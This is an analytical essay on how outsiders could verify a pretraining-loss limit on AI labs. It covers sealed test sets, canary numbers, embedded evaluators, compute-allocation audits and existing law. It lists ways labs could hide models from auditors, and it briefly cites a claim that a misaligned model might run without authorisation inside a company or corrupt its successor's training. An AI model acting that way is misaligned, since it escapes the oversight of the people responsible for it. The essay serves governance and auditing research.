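If the text already exists when the lab commits to its weights, the reliability of the result depends on how well the holder has protected the text. One person with a copy of the files could ruin the test. The holder can encrypt the files and use secret sharing to split the key among five organisations, so that any three together can recover the key but any two learn nothing about it.

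The holder should also prepare more text than the test needs, for example 2,000 files for a test of 400. After the lab has committed to its weights, a public lottery can determine which files count, so the holder can't pick the ones that suit a favoured lab.

The files may still leak, and random numbers can help reveal it. Suppose the holder adds a random 12-digit number to the end of each file and leaves the number out of the score. A model that has never seen the file can only guess, so its total loss on the number should be about 12 × ln 10, or 27.6 nats. A loss of 5 nats would mean that the model gave the right number a probability of about 0.7 per cent instead of one in a trillion, which would be overwhelming evidence that the file had leaked. A loss of 27.6 nats would be only weak evidence that it hadn't, because a model may be trained on a file without memorising the number.

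### A worked protocol for one score

The following example combines protected hardware with an embedded evaluator. The limit is 0.252 bits per byte, or 0.70 nats per token at four bytes per token.

| Step | What happens | What still rests on trust |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Seal the text | The holder encrypts 2,000 recent files, splits the key and publishes a hash of the collection | The holder has not shown the files to any lab |
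| 2. Commit to the model | The lab publishes a hash of its weights and names the checkpoint | The lab has named the right checkpoint |
| 3. Check the model's identity | An embedded evaluator compares the hash with training records and the product's weights | The records are genuine, and the evaluator is competent and independent |
| 4. Choose the files | A public lottery selects 400 files, totalling a million bytes | Nobody has rigged the lottery |
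| 5. Prepare the machine | Both sides check its attestation and release their keys | The chip maker's keys are safe, and nobody has tampered with the machine |
| 6. Test the program | The evaluator inspects the code and scores an altered open-weight model with a known loss | The code treats the lab's model in the same way |
| 7. Score the model | The program calculates a total loss of 180,000 nats and checks the random numbers for signs of a leak | The program has no hidden errors |
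| 8. Publish | The evaluator signs and releases the score of 0.260 bits per byte, together with the hashes and a list of all runs | The evaluator has not left out a run |
| 9. Allow a second check | The holder keeps the files sealed so that another evaluator can repeat the test, then publishes them when it retires the set | The lab keeps the original weights |

The score of 0.260 equals 0.72 nats per token, so the model is within the limit. A cryptographic proof produced by the lab on the protected machine could replace much of the trust in steps 5 to 7. Without protected hardware, the evaluator could run the same test on the lab's own computers and then discard the 400 files.

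Step 3 is the hardest to replace. A lab could train a model to a loss of 0.65 but submit an earlier checkpoint from the same run, with a valid hash and proof. To catch this, the evaluator would have to see the complete training records and know that the lab hadn't kept a second set.

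## How would anyone know that every relevant model has been measured?

At present, nobody outside a lab could know. A score covers only one set of weights, so a lab can report it correctly while leaving out a second, stronger model it has trained. To find such a model, an outsider would need to know how many chips the lab has, what they ran and which models resulted. A detailed plan for recording this appeared in November 2026. The plan would probably expose a very large undeclared training run, but most Claude models released in 2026 took so little computing that a run of the same size could fit within the plan's margin of error.

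### Which models a limit has to cover

A limit that covers only released models would miss the strongest ones. If Anthropic had promised to release no model below 0.235 on its own scale, it could have kept the promise, because its best released model, Fable 5.2, is at 0.237. It could still have trained its internal models of September and November past the limit.

The November model is well ahead of anything customers can use. 机器之心 reports that it scores 186.3 on Anthropic's capability index, against 179.4 for Fable 5.2. The 6.9-point gap is larger than the step from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1. It equals about six months of progress at the rate Anthropic estimates for its earlier models, 13.6 points a year. Anthropic has no index score for OpenAI's unreleased model.

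Internal models should also be counted because of how labs can use them. Kaplan's main worry is AI that speeds up AI research, and a lab's researchers can use its best model long before customers can. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) adds that a misaligned model might run without authorisation inside the company or try to corrupt its successor's training. Until recently, outside evaluators often saw only the final checkpoint, shortly before release.

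Other models could escape a carelessly worded limit too.

| Kind of model | How it could escape | Rule that would cover it |
|---|---|---|
| Unfinished | The lab never declares pretraining complete | Count any checkpoint that staff use or train further |
| Merged | Averaging the weights of several models can lower the loss with almost no computing | Treat the result as a new model |
| Distilled | A small model imitates a stronger one and stays within the limit itself | Score the stronger model as well |
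| Trained further | The lab resumes next-token prediction after the official test | Score the model again |
| Trained for another objective | The model has no comparable loss | Apply a capability limit instead |

Kaplan thinks a cap might push labs into the fourth case, according to 机器之心. His example of the last case is text diffusion, in which a model refines a whole passage instead of predicting it from left to right. Larsen and colleagues doubt that people would always agree on what counts as gaming the measure. They would want technical auditors to read the pretraining code and data, and perhaps to train a model a little further to bring out abilities the lab had hidden.

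A rule covering every set of weights would be unworkable, because labs train many small experimental models. The agreement could exempt models with no chance of coming near the limit, but somebody would have to predict which ones those are.

### Acting before the loss is known

A lab knows a model's final loss only after training it. Pachocki sees an advantage in being able to measure loss before reinforcement learning begins, but by then the pretrained model already exists. A limit on pretraining therefore has to apply to forecasts of that loss or to checkpoints during the run.

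Developers forecast loss with scaling laws, formulas they fit to small training runs. A simple version is

L(C) = E + a × C^(−b)

where C is the number of operations used in training, E is the lowest loss the method could approach, and a and b are constants. *Scaling Laws*, an online textbook chapter, explains that loss depends so smoothly on a model's size, training data and computing that teams stake a year of cluster time on the extrapolation.

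Suppose a lab trains three small models and gets the invented losses in the first three rows below. The formula fits them exactly if E is 0.50 and each tenfold increase in computing cuts the rest of the loss by a fifth, which makes b about 0.097.

| Operations | Loss | Loss above E |
|---|---|---|
| 10²² | 1.000 | 0.500 |
| 10²³ | 0.900 | 0.400 |
| 10²⁴ | 0.820 | 0.320 |
| 10²⁵ (forecast) | 0.756 | 0.256 |
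| 10²⁶ (forecast) | 0.705 | 0.205 |

With a limit of 0.70, the lab could plan a run of 10²⁶ operations, but one of 1.3 × 10²⁶ would cross the limit. Small changes in a single score can shift this forecast considerably. If the third model had scored 0.825 instead of 0.820, the same calculation would give 0.727 at 10²⁶ operations, and a score of 0.815 would give 0.681, well past the limit. Labs get much steadier forecasts because they fit their formulas to many more than three runs, but a lab that wanted to start a large run could still choose a fit that kept the forecast within the limit.

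Forecasts of loss have a good record. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had predicted GPT-4's final loss on the company's own code from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing. Academic researchers have predicted the loss of a model with 1.4 billion weights from experiments that took 300 times less computing. Task scores are harder to predict. In tests on models with 7 and 13 billion weights, predictions came within 2 points on four standard tasks but missed by an average of 6.9 points on four others, where scores also varied a lot between neighbouring checkpoints. These results favour loss over benchmarks as a basis for limits set in advance. But near 0.70, an error of 1 per cent is 0.007, about a third of the width of Pachocki's range of 0.68 to 0.70.

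Outsiders without the small runs can only extend the published curve, which is much riskier. The trend that Cotra and Denain fitted to OpenAI's models before February 2026 would have put a limit 0.10 below the latest model four and a half years away. At the rate since then, it was less than eight months away. A scaling law also holds only for one way of training, so a lab that changes its data or methods has to fit a new one. An auditor still using the old formula would expect too high a loss.

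A workable rule could combine forecasts with checkpoints. Before a large run, the lab would give an auditor its forecast and the small runs it was based on. During the run, the lab would score checkpoints at agreed points and stop if they showed that the finished model would cross the limit. The loss usually drops when the lab lowers the learning rate at the end of training, so the raw scores are not enough to show this. If the limit were 0.70, for example, a model could score 0.725 at a checkpoint and fall to 0.695 in that last phase, and the lab would appear to be within the limit until the final days. To find out earlier, the lab could copy the checkpoint, lower the learning rate on the copy over a short extra run, and score the result.

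The forecasts could also determine which models are exempt from registration. A lab might have to register only those it expected to finish within 0.05 of the limit, plus any that turned out better than expected. If its models kept beating their forecasts, the auditor could demand a wider margin.

### What computing records would show

Forecasts and checkpoints help only with runs the auditor knows about. Promises not to train raise the same problem. 机器之心 reports that on 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks. No perplexity test can confirm this, because there is no model to score. An evaluator would have to check how Anthropic was using its chips.

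*Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) divides that work into two parts. Auditors must verify that the computing they can see does what the company claims, and that the company has no hidden computing. Lifland argues that nearly every plan for slowing AI, including plans to approve training runs in advance, needs both. He describes his confidence in these arguments as medium. He writes for the AI Futures Project, which wants companies to start slowing down as soon as possible.

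In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, his colleagues Dean and Larsen (2026) describe records in which each company would log every job on its chips, with the chip type, the time window and the hours used. The entry for a research job would also include the owner, the code, the datasets, and any other jobs or AI agents that the job started. The entry for a model answering customers or staff would include the model, the account, the number of tokens, whether the output fed into training, and transcripts except where the company had agreed not to retain them.

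The company would then convert the hours on different chips to a common unit, such as Nvidia H100 hours, and sort the jobs using both AI and human classification. Dean and Larsen count a job as capabilities work if it has any positive effect on capabilities, even if it also helps safety. The table shows their two example disclosures, one for a company under no restriction and one for a company that has moved most of its computing to other uses.

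| Use of computing | No restriction | After reallocation |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research and development | 64% | 19% |
| Customer traffic that feeds into training | 2% | 1% |
| Other customer traffic | 19% | 51% |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research and development | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

People will argue about where capabilities work ends and other research begins. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) propose erring towards counting too much as capabilities work, but ignoring activities that use little computing power. They note that the simplest definition would count everything an AI company does, but this would leave no computing power for safety research.

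To enforce a perplexity limit, an auditor could ask an easier question, which is whether a job trained a model to predict text. The auditor would also need to know which model the job produced, but Dean and Larsen's log entry for a research job records the code and data and has no field for the model. If the lab added a hash of every checkpoint the job saved, an auditor could trace each large training job to a registered score. The auditor could also check whether the models in use have registered scores. If the log showed staff sending requests to a model called "m6-preview" that had no registered score, the lab would have to explain why.

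Merging would still be hard to detect by monitoring training, because averaging two sets of weights takes almost no chip time. Once staff started using the merged model, it would appear in the log like any other model.

### How auditors would sample, and the 6 per cent estimate

In Dean and Larsen's plan, the company might publish its allocation every two weeks, and an outside auditor would verify it. Each report would describe the method, the estimated error rate and any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve. It would also describe a number of projects outside capabilities work, for example 30, drawn at random in proportion to the computing they used. This weighting makes a big project more likely to come up. If a share h of the computing in that category is mislabelled, the chance that at least one of 30 draws hits it is

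1 − (1 − h)³⁰

Suppose a lab has computing equal to a million H100s and spends 11 per cent of it on other research, as in the second example. A pretraining run on 10,000 chips, disguised as safety work, would use about 9 per cent of the computing in that category. A single report would have a 94 per cent chance of including the run, and two reports in a month would raise the chance above 99 per cent. The auditor would still have to recognise the run, which means opening the code and the data instead of relying on the company's description.

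Sampling can't find a job that never entered the log. To find one, the auditor has to count the company's chips, using purchase records, electricity use and cloud contracts, and compare the total with the hours logged. Dean and Larsen also want companies to state that they haven't used outside computing to get around the disclosure. They would have companies report through a channel that punishes false statements, starting with the safety frameworks that California's SB 53 requires and moving to financial disclosures or regulation. They expect this to make chief executives and boards check their own companies more carefully, though they concede that executives might still lie and that staff might hide work from them.

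Dean and Larsen don't think the basic version is robust enough to verify a slowdown, because companies would be under strong pressure to cheat. In a supplement on auditing, they argue that additional measures could hold the error to about 6 per cent even under such pressure. That figure is an estimate, and nobody has yet measured the error of a working system. In the blog version, they write that they are "not very confident in any given detail" and published quickly because they consider the matter urgent.

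An error of 6 per cent would be acceptable for their own purpose. If a company promised to use no more than 20 per cent of its computing for capabilities work and actually used 26, it would still have cut that work by more than half from the 66 per cent in the first example. A perplexity limit leaves less room for error, because one hidden model is enough to break it. Six per cent of a million H100s is 60,000 chips. At a typical 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second each, they could perform about 1.9 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days.

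### Training runs too small to stand out

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and its chief architect, said in early December that most Claude models released in 2026 needed fewer than 10²⁶ computing operations each, and that many needed far fewer, according to 机器之心.

The table shows how many H100s a run would occupy, using the same assumption about speed.

| Size of run | Chips for 30 days | Chips for 90 days | Share of a million chips over 90 days |
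|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ operations | 96,000 | 32,000 | 3.2% |
| 3 × 10²⁵ operations | 29,000 | 9,600 | 1.0% |
| 10²⁵ operations | 9,600 | 3,200 | 0.3% |

An auditor who looked only for unusually large jobs would easily miss the smaller runs, particularly if the lab split the work across several sites. Detecting them from outside would be even harder. A run on 9,600 chips draws about 13 megawatts, at roughly 1.4 kilowatts per chip including cooling, which would not stand out among a leading lab's data centres.

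Any fixed threshold also becomes less useful as training methods improve. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with the public methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better models made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, the same ability required about 1/44 of the computing in 2025 that it had in 2019, which means the requirement nearly halved every year. Their largest runs used 10¹⁹ operations, a ten-millionth of 10²⁶, so the rate may be different for leading models.

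According to 机器之心, Kaplan thinks a developer could possibly stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10²⁶ operations in one run, even with no restriction on its internal research. But he adds that labs still need a great deal of computing for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. This helps the auditor, because a lab could hide one pretraining run more easily than all the experiments that made the run worthwhile. However, the lab could do those experiments openly and hide only the final run.

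McCandlish's figure therefore strongly supports keeping complete logs. A threshold can save work by exempting tiny jobs, but it would have to be far below 10²⁶ and fall over time. The threshold could also depend on the forecast loss, which accounts for better methods.

### Who could require the measurements

Larsen and colleagues point out that Pachocki's essay doesn't name anyone to judge compliance. The nearest thing the United States has to a framework is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Reuters reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January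 2027.

The companies signed the Accord nearly eight weeks before Pachocki published his proposal, and the reported commitments don't mention perplexity. The January standards could still help if they required each company to keep a complete list of its models and let the auditor compare that list with computing records. An auditor who checked only that the company had a safety team and followed its procedures would have no reason to look for a model missing from the list.

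The quality of the auditors is a separate worry. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls the unsettled question of who audits the auditors a giant loophole. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) argues that careful auditors need rules to protect them from competitors who undercut them with poor work. Both articles come from people in the auditing business who could gain from such rules, but the concern is reasonable, because a company that chooses and pays its own auditor can look for one that asks few questions about its chips.

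According to Anthropic, the Accord lets companies partner with either auditors or evaluators. Finding every model is closer to an auditor's work, although an evaluator with broad access could do it too. Anthropic considers information about its computing and training too commercially sensitive to publish, and gives evaluators access to confidential material instead. This would fit Lifland's version of the records, in which public disclosure is desirable but not essential.

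Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has had the legal power to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (August 2026). The EU's AI Act doesn't mention perplexity either. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and providers must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that level or learning that they will.

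This duty is closer to a register of models than the Accord is, and its threshold would cover many runs below 10²⁶. But the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. A lab could argue that models used only by its own researchers are exempt, and both labs' charts show those models to be the furthest ahead.

Two American state laws, SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, use a higher threshold of 10²⁶ operations to define frontier models. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic has called since June for a threshold of 10²⁵ for large developers. SB 53 could nevertheless make a voluntary perplexity limit binding, because it requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A lab that wrote the limit and the computing records into its framework would break the law by ignoring them, although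 the penalty is tiny compared with the cost of training a leading model.

### Labs outside an agreement

Any agreement among the six companies would leave out Mistral in France and Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot, the maker of Kimi. Many of these labs publish their weights, so outsiders can measure the released models without permission. Ivanov has done this for 19 open-weight models. If a shared test existed, its organisers could score each new base model soon after its release and publish how far it was from the limit.

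Some labs, however, publish only the finished model. If the limit is a loss of 0.70, a finished model that scores 0.69 has clearly crossed it. But post-training can raise the loss on ordinary text, so a finished model that scores 0.73 may come from a base model that scored below 0.70. A lab can also keep its best model private and publish a weaker one.

Open weights also create a problem for members of the agreement. Suppose an outside lab publishes a base model with a loss of 0.69 and a member builds a product on it. The member has not trained a model past the 0.70 limit, but it now has one the agreement would have forbidden it to train. The rules would have to either cover the models a lab uses as well as those it trains, or allow every member to train models as good as the best one available for download.

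It is uncertain how much outsiders would gain while members held back. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) argues that slower progress in the United States would also slow Chinese companies, because they would have weaker American models to distil and less advanced algorithms and models to steal. This is plausible to the extent that those companies depend on American work, but they also do their own pretraining research, and the argument includes no estimate of how much each contributes to their progress. The paper describes its proposals as the product of less than a week's work.

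Bringing reluctant labs or governments into a treaty would require ways to verify computing without trusting the owner of the chips. David (in Somerville) (2026), who says he is not an expert, concludes in his survey *Recent work on AI workload verification* that the technical tools are not ready to deploy. He thinks a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and using inspectors and satellites to check that they stayed off. Better tools would let the data centres run again for permitted work. Without such tools, the other parties might not learn that an outside lab had crossed a perplexity limit until it released the weights, when anyone could download the model.
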